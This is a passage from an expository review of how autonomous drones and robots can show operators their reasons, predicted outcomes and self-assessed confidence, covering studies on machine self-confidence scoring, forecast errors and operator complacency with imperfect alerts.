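| Wright and colleagues, 2016 | Age of the report | No clear gain |

The case for showing reasons is therefore stronger than the case for showing predictions, at least when people have to accept or reject advice. Predictions seem to help people understand what the agent will do, which may matter more to an operator who only watches the drone fly.

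Trust ratings do not resolve the question, because studies disagree on whether showing uncertainty raises trust. Mercado and colleagues' participants trusted the agent more only when they saw its uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues' participants trusted it most with predictions and slightly less with uncertainty, though the drop was not significant. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two experiments with displays built on the model, also found that uncertainty did not raise trust further.

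A cleaner experiment would use four displays: the plan alone, the plan with reasons, the plan with a prediction, and all three together. The second and third should contain about the same amount of text. The experiment should include some agent mistakes caused by missing information and others caused by badly weighted aims, because reasons and predictions may help operators notice different mistakes.

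### Getting a prediction out of a learned policy

In these experiments, the researchers decided what reasons and predictions the agent would display. A real drone's policy may be a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions without producing reasons or predictions. Programmers often train such policies by *reinforcement learning*, in which the software tries actions in a simulator and collects rewards. For the bridge drone, the designer might set a reward of 10 points for each pier photographed and a penalty of 100 points for losing the drone.

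In one common form, the software learns a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. After each step in the simulator, it adjusts the number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the best action there. The step size α controls how fast Q changes, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In flight, the drone takes the action with the highest Q.

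The numbers alone mean little to an operator. At the start of the bridge example, with three piers and 60 per cent of the charge left, the drone might have a Q of 13 for continuing and −1 for returning. The Q for continuing would be 13 whether the drone averaged 1.3 piers with no risk of being lost or 2.6 piers with a 13 per cent chance of being lost.

To recover the difference, the programmer can have the software keep a second set of numbers during training, one for each kind of outcome k:

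H_k(s, a) ← H_k(s, a) + α [ o_k + γ H_k(s′, a′) − H_k(s, a) ]

where o_k is 1 if that outcome occurs at this step and 0 if it doesn't. The two rules have the same form. If both sets of numbers start at zero and go through the same steps, Q always equals the sum of the H_k values, each multiplied by its reward. With γ = 1, H gives the average number of piers and the probability of a loss that the policy has learned to expect. With neural networks in place of tables, the match is only approximate.

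Continuing might have values of 2.6 piers and a 0.13 chance of loss, so Q = 26 − 13 = 13. Returning might have values of no piers and a 0.01 chance of loss, so Q = −1. The operator can now see both the benefit and the risk of continuing.

These learned expectations may differ from the outcome distribution that a simulator computes with today's wind. If the drone trained mostly in light wind, its H might give a 1 per cent chance of loss when rollouts in the present wind give 13 per cent. The rollouts are the better forecast, but the learned expectations are better evidence of why the drone continues, because they come from the same training as the values it uses to select actions. Displaying both numbers would show the operator that the drone's training did not prepare it for this wind.

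### Comparing the chosen action with an alternative

A computer can test whether recalling the drone would reduce its 13 per cent chance of loss by simulating each flight twice with the same gusts, once with the drone continuing and once with it returning immediately. If the drone is lost in 26 of 200 flights when it continues and in two of the same 200 when it returns, recalling it would cut the risk from 13 per cent to 1 per cent, but the drone would cover 2.6 fewer piers on average.

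The designer has to decide how long the alternative lasts. If the computer changes only the drone's next action and then lets the policy take over again, the drone may fly towards the van for one second, cover 2 metres against the wind, and turn back to the pier. The two results would be almost identical, and the operator could wrongly conclude that returning makes no difference. The comparison is useful only if the simulated drone keeps flying towards the van.

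However, the drone might never do that under its own policy. Its learned values for the flight home may then be based on very little practice, so the designer should take the prediction from a simulator instead. Comparing the drone's choice with an action it would never take also doesn't show which options it was choosing between. To show that, the display should compare the choice with the drone's own second choice, such as another pier.

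The two comparisons serve different purposes. An operator considering whether to step in needs to see the result of a command they can give, even if the drone is very unlikely to choose it by itself. An engineer trying to find out why the policy ranks one pier above another needs to see the drone's second choice.

Operators can also propose the alternative themselves. Cha and colleagues describe several interfaces by Shaikh and Goodrich for telling a robot how to balance speed, stealth and safety. In one, the user drew a path on the map and saw how it compared with the best and worst possible paths. Users found this interface the hardest to use and the least appealing, and preferred one where they mixed their priorities like colours on a palette. Drawing a whole route to ask about it is probably too much work for an operator who has only seconds to decide.

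### Does a predicted outcome explain the decision?

A display can accurately predict what a drone will do without showing why. In one recorded mission that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed to students, a drone mistook a ball for a person and started tracking it. A display could have correctly predicted that the drone would follow the object for the next minute, but the operator would have had to see both the camera picture and the label "person" to discover the mistake.

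The reason may also be how the drone weighs the outcomes. In the bridge example, continuing has the higher Q if the penalty for losing the drone is below about 217 points. The designer chose 100, which makes a drone worth ten piers. An operator whose company would give up 50 piers to save a drone could agree with every number on the display and still want the drone to return.

The factor γ can make a reason even harder to see. Suppose the drone makes one decision per second and γ is 0.99. A loss ten minutes from now counts for only 0.24 per cent of its full weight (0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0024), so the penalty of 100 shrinks to about a quarter of a point. A photograph in two and a half minutes is still worth 2.2 points, so the drone would fly on to the next pier even if the forecast showed it was certain to run out of charge on the way home. The forecast would warn the operator in time, but it would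 not show that the policy gives almost no weight to losses that far ahead.

Some drones simulate several actions with a model of the world, which may itself be a trained neural network, and pick the action with the best predicted result. If the display shows those same predictions, the operator sees what the decision was based on, though the choice also depends on the weights. A policy network that maps sensor readings directly to an action makes no such forecast. A separate simulator can predict the results of that network's actions, but its forecast played no part in the choice.

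The supply robot belongs to the first group, since it predicts how an action will affect its resources. This could be why predictions helped participants in Selkowitz and colleagues' experiment understand the robot's reasoning. The result may not carry over to a policy network.

An experimenter can test whether people understand the reason for a drone's decision by asking what it would do in a new situation. Suppose the drone turns back with 40 per cent charge in a strong wind. With 70 per cent charge in the same wind, it should also turn back if the wind caused the decision, but carry on if the low charge did. Participants who have seen only "lands with 10 per cent" can't tell which to expect.

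### Explaining decisions during a search

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang designed explanations for DroneResponse, a system in which several drones search for missing people. When a drone changes its behaviour, a box appears with the event, the drone's response and the reason. In one example, the camera software detects mist, so the drone flies lower and slower to see the ground better. The operator can acknowledge the change or suspend it. The box opens automatically because an operator who hasn't noticed the change wouldn't think to ask about it.

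The designers first tested the display on 26 students in a course on drone software, who watched recorded missions and wrote down what was happening. When several things happened at once, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check them all. The designers responded by showing the full box only when the drone's confidence in its decision was below a set level. Above that level, only a coloured border showed that the drone was acting on its own. They also put the relevant video frames inside the box so the operator could check the drone's report without searching the screen.

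Hiding explanations when confidence is high makes room for the doubtful cases, but the software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If it identified the ball as a person with 95 per cent confidence, the box would stay closed when the operator most needed the picture. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend prioritising explanations of behaviour that could endanger the mission. A designer could combine the two rules and open the box whenever confidence is low or a mistake could endanger the mission.

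In *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, Wang (2023) tested displays with different levels of detail in a simulated wilderness search. Participants assigned search areas, planned drone routes and looked for objects, with help from software that estimated where the lost person had gone. Decisions were most accurate but slowest with the most detailed display. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the software rose with more detail, then fell at the highest level. In a second study, though, the most detailed of the fixed displays received the highest ratings, so how much detail is too much seems to depend on the design.

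Findings on response times were also mixed in other studies. Mercado and colleagues found no delay, but the 2018 paper on the transparency model describes an experiment by Helldin and others in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved target classification but slowed decisions and raised workload.

Wang's second study also tested a display that adjusted its level of detail to the participant's trust in the software. Trust grew about as fast as with the most detailed display, and participants had less to read. For a drone operator, signs that the drone may be wrong would be a better basis for adjusting the detail than trust. At the bridge, the display could keep "next pier, then home, 31 per cent at landing" in view, and open the full explanation as soon as the measured headwind differed from the 3 metres per second assumed in that estimate.

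## Can a drone's forecast of its own success help a supervisor?

Before a mission starts, the drone has made no decisions for a display to explain, so the operator mainly needs to know whether it is likely to do the job well enough to be worth sending. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) defines *machine self-confidence* as an autonomous agent's own estimate of its ability to carry out a task to the required standard, given the uncertainty in its surroundings and the limits of its software. The software computes this estimate by scoring its own model, plan and results, mostly through simulations.

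The idea goes back to a 2015 paper by Hutchins and others, who designed a panel to show the operator a machine's confidence level. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), experts had to set the confidence values in advance for every situation the machine could encounter. Later researchers, mostly at the University of Colorado Boulder, wanted the software to calculate them.

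### Five reasons to be confident or not

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, set out the resulting framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). It has five factors, which for the bridge inspection might work as follows:

- *Outcome assessment* asks whether the simulated missions reach the operator's minimum, such as two piers photographed.
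- *Solver quality* asks whether the planning software found a good plan or had to stop with a poor one.
- *Model quality* asks whether the simulation matches the real world, including the wind.
- *Alignment with user intent* asks whether the software is pursuing what the operator wants. It would be low if the software treats a lost drone as costing ten piers and the operator's company would say fifty.
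- *Past experience* asks how this drone, or others like it, did on similar missions.

Solver quality compares the drone's planner with a slower one that engineers trust. Running the slow planner before every mission would remove the benefit of using a faster one, so engineers train a model to predict how well the trusted planner would do and compare the drone's planner with that prediction. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) tested the measure on planners that searched one or three moves ahead, using a trusted planner that searched eight.

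A problem with one factor can lower the score on another. Israelsen and colleagues describe a delivery vehicle whose planner had not finished calculating its policy. Every simulated run went badly, so outcome assessment gave the lowest possible score. The score was correct, but a supervisor who saw only that score might blame the road network and cancel a delivery that more computing time could have saved. They suggest showing the scores for all five factors, or only the lowest score as a summary. A display that shows only the lowest score should also name the factor it belongs to.

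Much of the framework is still a proposal. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) wrote in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* that researchers had fully implemented only outcome assessment and solver quality. They added a version of model quality themselves. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for the user intent part, which would check whether the software's description of a task includes everything the user cares about.

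### Scoring the simulated missions

The first version of outcome assessment used the total reward from each rollout, so the supervisor had to set a minimum in reward points. Few operators would know whether 40 points is a good mission. *Generalized outcome assessment* (GOA) uses results that the operator already understands:

1. The computer runs the mission many times in simulation and records one result each time, such as the number of targets visited.
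2. It sorts the results into classes and numbers them from least to most desirable. Each class has a number z.
3. The operator sets the lowest acceptable class, z*.
4. The computer compares the results that reach the minimum with those that fall short, giving more weight to results farther from it.

If P(z) is the share of rollouts in class z, the two sides of the comparison are

U = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), over all classes with z ≥ z*

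L = Σ (z* − z) P(z), over all classes with z < z*

and the score is

GOA = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score is 1 if every rollout reaches the minimum and −1 if none does. The "+ 1" in U gives a rollout exactly at the minimum a nonzero weight, the same as that of a rollout one class short.

Suppose a computer simulates a mission 25 times, and the operator wants the drone to visit at least four targets. The drone visits five targets in 10 rollouts, four in 8, three in 5 and one in 2. The rollouts with five targets count double and those with four count once, which gives 20 + 8 = 28. On the other side, the rollouts with three targets count once and those with one target count three times, which gives 5 + 6 = 11. Dividing both totals by 25 would not change the result, so

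GOA = (28 − 11) / (28 + 11) = 0.44

The success rate is 18 out of 25, or 72 per cent. If the two worst rollouts had visited three targets instead of one, the success rate would not change, but the score would rise to (28 − 7) / (28 + 7) = 0.60. Unlike a success rate, the score therefore reflects how badly the failures turn out.

The 2024 paper by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir uses a scale from 0 to 1. The printed formula can't give a score below 0.5, but the robot in the paper reported "very bad confidence", which requires a score below 0.25. The software presumably applied the formula to the logarithm of U/L instead of U/L, which gives U/(U + L), the 2025 score on a different scale.

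The display no longer shows reward points, but somebody still has to decide how bad a loss is, because the score depends on how the designer numbers the classes. In the first bridge forecast, the drone finished all three piers and came back in 124 of 200 rollouts, came back with piers unfinished in 50, and was lost in 26. Suppose the designer numbers these results 3, 2 and 1, and the operator's minimum is that the drone comes back. Then U is proportional to 2 × 124 + 50 = 298 and L to 26, so the score is 0.84. If the designer instead places a loss ten steps below coming back, L is proportional to 260 and the score drops to 0.07, even though the forecast chance of losing the drone is still 13 per cent.

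### What a verbal label leaves out

Researchers usually turn the score into a phrase, such as "good confidence", so a supervisor can read it quickly. In the 2025 paper, a score above 0.2 is "good" and one above 0.5 is "very good". In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) used the same words for a reward-based score, but "very good" started at 0.75. The table applies both sets of labels to three missions with a minimum of four targets.

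| Targets visited in 25 rollouts | Success rate | Score | 2025 label | 2022 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five in 10, four in 8, three in 5, one in 2 | 72% | 0.44 | Good | Good |
| Five in 10, four in 8, three in 7 | 72% | 0.60 | Very good | Good |
| Five in 9, four in 14, none in 2 | 92% | 0.60 | Very good | Good |

The last two missions carry different risks, but an operator can't see this from their scores and labels, which are the same. In one, the drone often misses the minimum, but only by one target. In the other, it nearly always succeeds but occasionally visits nothing, perhaps because it crashes soon after launch. An operator who must not lose the drone would prefer the first, and one who needs four targets today would prefer the second.

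A label also looks more certain than it is. With 25 rollouts, the score of 0.44 has a standard error of about 0.2. A second batch of 25 could easily produce the label "very good", and occasionally "fair". The computer would need about 400 rollouts to reduce the standard error to 0.05.

The display could instead show "four or more targets in 18 of 25 runs, worst run one target". This takes a little longer to read, but includes the minimum, the number of runs and the worst result. An experimenter would still have to check that people understand it. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) asked about 100 online participants to read back the robot's reported success rate before rating how much they trusted it. It also asked whether they had enough information to judge the robot's ability. Asking the same questions about "good confidence" would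 show what operators think the phrase means.

### A forecast for a surveillance drone

The 2025 paper applies the score to a simulated fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of 2.6 metres. The drone had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as possible. Conlon and colleagues first simulated 40,000 one-minute flights with random commands and trained a neural network on them to predict the drone's next state. In flight, the software used this world model to try out sequences of commands. It carried out the first command of the best sequence, then planned again a second later.

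For each forecast, the computer ran 25 rollouts in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of 7.07 metres per second. Conlon and colleagues then considered the questions a supervisor might ask before launch.

| Minimum | Results in calm air | Label | Results in wind | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of charge left | Average 52%, standard deviation 23 | Very good | Average 27%, standard deviation 23 | Very bad |
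| First target within 20 seconds | Average 17 s, standard deviation 4 | Very good | Average 16 s, standard deviation 8 | Very good |
| Three targets | Three in almost every rollout | Very good | Average 2.5, from none to four | Fair |
| Four targets | As above | Very bad | As above | Very bad |

In calm air, the score was 1 for three targets and −1 for four. In wind, the score for three targets was between −0.2 and 0.2. For charge, the scores in both calm air and wind were above 0.5 when the minimum was 10 per cent and below −0.5 when it was 70 per cent. For minimums between these, the score was always higher in calm air.

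The scores respond sensibly to the wind, but some of the labels are misleading. According to the paper, "very good" means a high certainty of success. If the charge left in calm air roughly follows a bell curve, it would be below 40 per cent in about three flights out of ten. The formula still gives a score of about 0.6, which counts as "very good". The label for reaching the first target within 20 seconds is also "very good" in wind, although in some rollouts the drone arrived only in the last few seconds of the minute. A supervisor with troops or firefighters waiting for the picture would want to know about those late arrivals.

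The 25 rollouts took 46.7 seconds on a laptop, while calculating the score from them took less than a thousandth of a second. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, 400 would take over 12 minutes. That may be acceptable before launch. In the air, even 25 rollouts would take up most of a one-minute mission, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop to wait. A multicopter like the one at the bridge could hover, but doing so for 47 seconds would use about 3 per cent of its charge.

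No operator used these reports, and the supervisor's questions were the researchers' own examples, so the study doesn't show whether the labels would lead to better decisions. The test of the forecasts was also easy, because the rollouts ran in Gazebo, the simulator that supplied the training flights. The paper gives no results from separate flights that could have shown the predictions to be wrong.

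### Experiments with human supervisors

The evidence on human supervisors comes from studies of ground vehicles. Israelsen and others ran experiments in which people supervised a simulated vehicle that had to deliver goods while avoiding pursuers. Only some participants saw confidence reports. According to Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, the reports helped supervisors assign tasks the vehicle could manage and reject those it couldn't.

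In a 2022 experiment, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed recruited 155 participants through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each had to get a robot across a grid to a goal. The map showed the goal and the robot but left unexplored areas dark. Debris could knock the robot into a neighbouring square while it was driving itself. If the robot fell into a crater, the task failed. Participants could switch between automatic and manual control at any time, or abort.

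Participants started each task with five bonus points. They lost all five if the robot failed, three if they aborted, and a tenth of a point for every move they made by hand. Aborting at the start therefore lost fewer points on average than leaving everything to the robot only if the chance of failure was above 60 per cent. Making 30 moves by hand lost as many points as aborting.

Each participant did some tasks with no report and others with a sentence above the map, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". One group saw *informed* reports, which the computer based on 100 simulations of the task. For the other group, it picked one of the five labels at random. The researchers also varied how well the robot drove. Half of the robots always followed a good policy, while the rest chose at random about half the time. Participants did not know which kind of report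 or robot they had.

Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with no reports. They also aborted more often, so at least some of the improvement probably came from participants giving up on tasks that would have failed. This could still be good for a drone operator, because a cancelled flight usually costs less than a lost drone.

Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give a Cramér's V of 0.22, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. But their test statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks gives a value of about 0.15, which is usually considered small. The test also treated every task as independent, although each participant did about eight, which probably made the result look more certain than it was. The quality of the robot's driving mattered more, with a Cramér's V of 0.35.

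**Trust.** Participants rated the robot's capability and reliability after each group of tasks. Both ratings were slightly higher with informed reports than with none, but neither difference was statistically significant. The robot's driving had a large effect on both ratings. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) states in its abstract that the reports increased trust. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, so the effect on trust is uncertain.

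**Manual control.** The researchers measured how participants shared the driving with the formula

(robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

If the robot made 30 moves and the participant 10, the result is 0.5. Participants did significantly more of the driving when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". They still let the robot drive some of the way when its reported confidence was poor.

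The researchers found no significant difference in manual driving between "bad" and "very bad", or between "good" and "very good". Participants seem to have treated the scale mainly as a choice between letting the robot drive and taking over. If operators use five labels as two, the finer scale adds little, and where to put the boundary between the two becomes the most important design decision. Conlon and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that "fair" might have a separate use, as a cue for a supervisor to watch more closely without taking control.

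### Does the forecast help, or only the warning?

The informed reports may have helped because they predicted how the robot would do. They may also have helped simply by marking some tasks as hard, in which case a label such as "many craters" might have worked as well. Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants aborted more often because the reports gave them a hint of the task's difficulty. Any message about the robot, regardless of its content, may also have made people more careful.

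Conlon and colleagues could have used the random reports to test this last explanation. If failures had fallen as much with random labels as with informed ones, the content of the reports would not have mattered. But they left the random reports out of their statistical tests on failures and trust, and included them only when testing how participants shared the driving. In that test, people tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate.

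This shows that the labels affected what people did, even when they contained no information. A random "very good" on a dangerous course would have encouraged participants to leave the driving to the robot. The pattern of manual control is therefore weak evidence that participants judged the robot accurately, because they would have produced much the same pattern by obeying the labels without thinking.

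Random labels contain neither a forecast of the robot's success nor a rating of the task, so comparing the informed reports with them can't separate the two. The informed reports make the distinction harder still because, as the paper describes it, the computer simulated each course with the good policy, even for robots that then made half of their choices at random. A participant with one of these robots could read "very good confidence" and then watch it drive into a crater. For these robots, the report rated how hard the course was for a competent driver rather than forecasting the robot's own success.

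The computer also knew the whole course when it ran the simulations, while participants saw only the area around the robot and what it had already explored. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from information about hazards the participants couldn't see. Showing them the craters directly could have helped as much or more, since they would also have known where to take over.

A better test would vary the course and the robot separately. Participants could supervise a good or a poor robot on an easy or a hard course, with no report, a rating of the course, or a forecast for that robot on that course. The most useful case would be a poor robot on an easy course, where the rating would be reassuring but the forecast would be a warning. If people did no better with the forecast than with the rating, drone operators might need only accurate information about flying conditions, such as the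 weather.

### Updating the forecast during a mission

A forecast made before take-off goes out of date when conditions change. Repeating it continuously would be too slow, so Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir's 2024 method repeats it only when something unexpected happens. The computer saves the predicted positions from its first set of rollouts. Once a second, it compares the robot's measured position with the prediction for that moment. It then calculates a *surprise index*, the probability of a result at least as unusual as the one observed, so a low index means a big surprise.

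Suppose the rollouts predict that a drone will be 100 metres from the van at a certain moment, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the drone is actually 103 metres away, the index is 0.13, and if it is 105 metres away, the index is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, only the second measurement would trigger a new forecast. The method calculates an index for each coordinate and uses the lowest.

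Conlon and colleagues tested this with a wheeled robot in simulation and in a laboratory, with 20 runs for each condition. The table shows the average index.

| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| The model includes the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle across the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index took 3 milliseconds to calculate, whereas a new forecast from ten rollouts took about 46 seconds. In simulation, a higher threshold kept the forecast more accurate but used more of the mission time for computing. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that an earlier version of the method performed significantly better than simpler methods on a simulated delivery task with no human supervisor.

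For the 2024 paper, the researchers also ran ten demonstrations with a person in control. When the robot set off, its forecast gave high confidence that it would reach its goal within 100 seconds. Someone then put a cardboard box in its way. The robot stopped, the surprise index fell, and a new forecast gave "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove the robot round the box and handed back control. Another forecast gave "very good confidence", and the robot finished by itself.

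The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew how the system worked and what the demonstration was meant to show. The robot couldn't go round obstacles without help, so most people would have known to take over once they saw that it had stopped and that there was a box in the camera picture. The second report may have been more useful, because it indicated when the robot could continue alone. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it is not evidence that the reports improve a supervisor's decisions.

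The method can work only if it monitors the right variables. While the drone at the bridge hovers beside a pier, its autopilot holds it in place even if the wind rises, so its position would match the prediction almost perfectly. The surprise index would fall only when the drone turned for home and made slower progress than expected, which could be too late. The software would also need to monitor wind speed or motor power.

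The software also has to update the simulation to match what has changed. In the laboratory, a marker on the box helped the robot's camera identify it, and the computer added a box of similar size to the simulation. If the software at the bridge detected that the drone was flying too slowly but still simulated a headwind of 3 metres per second, it would waste time producing another wrong forecast.

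In a later experiment, 21 people supervised a real ground robot that updated its forecast while exploring an area. The experiment was designed to test whether the forecasts helped them divide their attention between the robot and other tasks. The project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, gives no results.

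## What happens when the prediction is wrong or the operator relies on it too much?

A forecast updated during a flight can still be wrong, for example if the simulator assumes the wrong wind conditions. An operator who has seen 50 correct forecasts has little reason to check the next one. The harm from a wrong forecast depends on how quickly the error grows and on whether the operator still looks at anything besides the forecast.

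### Where the errors come from

The prediction model is often inaccurate. For example, the headwind may be 1 metre per second stronger than the value the software uses, or the battery may drain faster in the cold than predicted.

The data can also be out of date. Suppose the radio link fails while the drone is flying at 12 metres per second. Ten seconds later, the drone may be 120 metres further on, hovering where it lost the link, or on its way back, depending on its stored instructions. A display that keeps extending the last known path shows only one of these possibilities.

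A learned model can also fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions, as noted earlier.

Other aircraft cause prediction errors when their pilots react to something. Suppose a light aircraft flying at 50 metres per second starts turning at three degrees per second. After five seconds, it is 33 metres from its position in a straight-line forecast. After 30 seconds, it has turned 90 degrees and is about 1,100 metres from its forecast position.

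Finally, a display may predict further ahead than its assumptions hold. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes two tools that US air traffic controllers used at the time. Conflict Alert assumed that each aircraft would keep its current speed and heading, and predicted only two to three minutes ahead. Conflict Probe predicted up to 20 minutes ahead, but it also used flight plans, presumably because few aircraft hold one heading for that long.

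### How quickly an error grows

Suppose a drone holds a fixed heading and airspeed, and the software's wind estimate is wrong by a steady ε metres per second. After t seconds, the predicted position is wrong by

e(t) = εt

A constant speed error of 1 metre per second makes the forecast position wrong by 5 metres after five seconds, 30 metres after 30 seconds and 120 metres after two minutes.

If the wind estimate is right on average but misses gusts, the resulting position errors partly cancel. For gusts that each last about τ seconds and whose speeds have a standard deviation σ, the typical position error after t seconds is roughly σ√(2τt) when t is much longer than τ. If the display treats an old position as the present one, the error starts large and stays the same as long as the drone flies straight.

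| Cause of the error | After 5 s | After 30 s | After 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wind error of 1 m/s | 5 m | 30 m | 120 m |
| Unpredicted gusts of about 1 m/s, each lasting about 5 seconds | 4 m | 16 m | 34 m |
| Position 3 seconds old, drone flying at 12 m/s | 36 m | 36 m | 36 m |

In this example, fresher position data would improve a five-second collision forecast far more than a better wind estimate would, but the wind matters most for a two-minute forecast.

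Many autopilots use satellite positioning to correct for drift, which removes most of the sideways error, but an error in the wind estimate still makes the battery forecast wrong. On the 1,200-metre flight back to the van, the drone uses about 1 extra percentage point of charge if the headwind is 4 metres per second instead of 3, and 13 extra points if it is 10 instead of 9. The wind estimate is wrong by the same amount in both cases, but the second error uses 12 times as much extra charge because the drone is barely moving forward against the stronger wind.

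### Unreliable alerts in a drone simulator

Most experiments on unreliable aids have tested alerts rather than predicted paths drawn on a display. An alert can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to sound when something is (a miss). A predicted path can be wrong in the same two ways, by showing a collision that would not happen or failing to show one that would.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched the gauges for system failures. One group had no help with the gauges, and another had an audible alert that was always right. For the other two groups, the alert made four errors for every ten failures. One of these groups got three false alarms and one miss, and the other got three misses and one false alarm.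 The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

| Measure | No alert | Always right | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time spent looking at the gauges when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Ground targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

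Pilots in every group detected every failure when they were not busy. While inspecting a target, they did worse with either of the unreliable alerts than with no alert.

Frequent false alarms reduced *compliance*, which means responding promptly to an alert. Busy pilots in this group took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about 4 seconds in the other two alert groups, and then spent several more seconds checking whether the failure was real. When misses were frequent, pilots responded to alerts quickly but kept checking the gauges while the alert was silent. This left them less time to watch the camera picture, and they found fewer ground targets, although the difference in targets found was only borderline significant.

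The groups were small, and each pilot experienced only ten failures. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley therefore ran a simpler test with many more errors, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. The two unreliable alerts were each right in 60 per cent of trials. All 32 errors were false alarms for one alert and misses for the other.

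Students whose alert gave false alarms were the worst at telling failures from normal readings. They took 1.9 seconds on average to respond to a failure, compared with 0.9 seconds for those whose alert missed failures and 0.8 for those with no alert. They also steered worse than students with a perfect alert, even when their own alert was silent. The false alarms apparently made them distrust it altogether, so they kept checking the gauge.

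The comparison was not quite even, though, because the alert with the false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and the one with the misses sounded in only eight. An alert that hardly ever sounds is much like having no alert, so it is not surprising that the group with the misses did about as well on the gauge task as the group without an alert. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the frequent interruptions may explain part of the harm.

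In a study of traffic displays, however, Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that alerts prone to misses hurt performance, and that performance improved with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss. This experiment is closer to a predicted-state display because its alerts were about future conflicts with other aircraft. A designer therefore can't assume that false alarms are always worse than misses. Which is worse depends on how often the alert sounds, how quickly the operator can check it, and how much harm a miss would do, which for a mid-air collision is far more than an unnecessary look at the map would do.

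Drawn forecasts may be harder to check than these alerts were. The students could immediately compare an alert with the gauge, but an operator who sees "10 per cent left at landing" has no gauge to compare it with and would have to recalculate the flight home.

### How accurate does a forecast have to be?

Rein and colleagues combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They estimated that an aid starts to help when it is right about 65 per cent of the time. An earlier analysis by Wickens and Dixon gave 70 per cent.

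These thresholds are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval around the 65 per cent threshold runs from 39 to 72 per cent. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and the threshold could not have been estimated without them. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the published version of Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Most participants were also beginners. Rein and colleagues point out that experienced controllers already perform well, so even an aid that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time might disturb their work more than it helps.

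The phrase "right 65 per cent of the time" is also ambiguous. Rein and colleagues measured how often Conflict Probe was right, using about 17,000 pairs of aircraft over the Washington area that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. With the best settings, the software was right 96 per cent of the time if they counted every pair for which it correctly gave no alert, but only 19 per cent of the time if they left those pairs out. Many of those pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them.

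The gap exists because conflicts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs are in conflict. Software that detects 91 per cent of conflicts and gives false alarms for 3.5 per cent of the other pairs will produce 91 true alerts and about 350 false ones. These rates are close to the best that Rein and colleagues report, and the result matches their finding of roughly four false alerts for every true one. Before engineers improved the settings, the ratio was about nine to one.

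When losses are rare, a company could truthfully advertise a loss forecast as 96 per cent accurate even if four out of five of its warnings were false. A drone operator would soon learn to ignore those warnings.

### Complacency and automation bias

An accurate forecast can cause the opposite problem, leading to the automation bias described earlier or to *complacency*, which means checking an aid less than its reliability justifies because it is usually right. At the bridge, a complacent operator never looks at the wind reading. An operator with automation bias sees that the wind has reached 10 metres per second but lets the drone continue because the display still shows it landing with 31 per cent.

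Wickens and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and found that those with an alert that never failed spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges as those without one. This was sensible, because they could rely on the alert and had other work to do. The same habit would be dangerous with a forecast that is right for months and then wrong once.

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005), experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. They performed better and had a lower workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than controllers working without it. An aid that is occasionally wrong can therefore make even experts less likely to notice a problem than if they had no aid.

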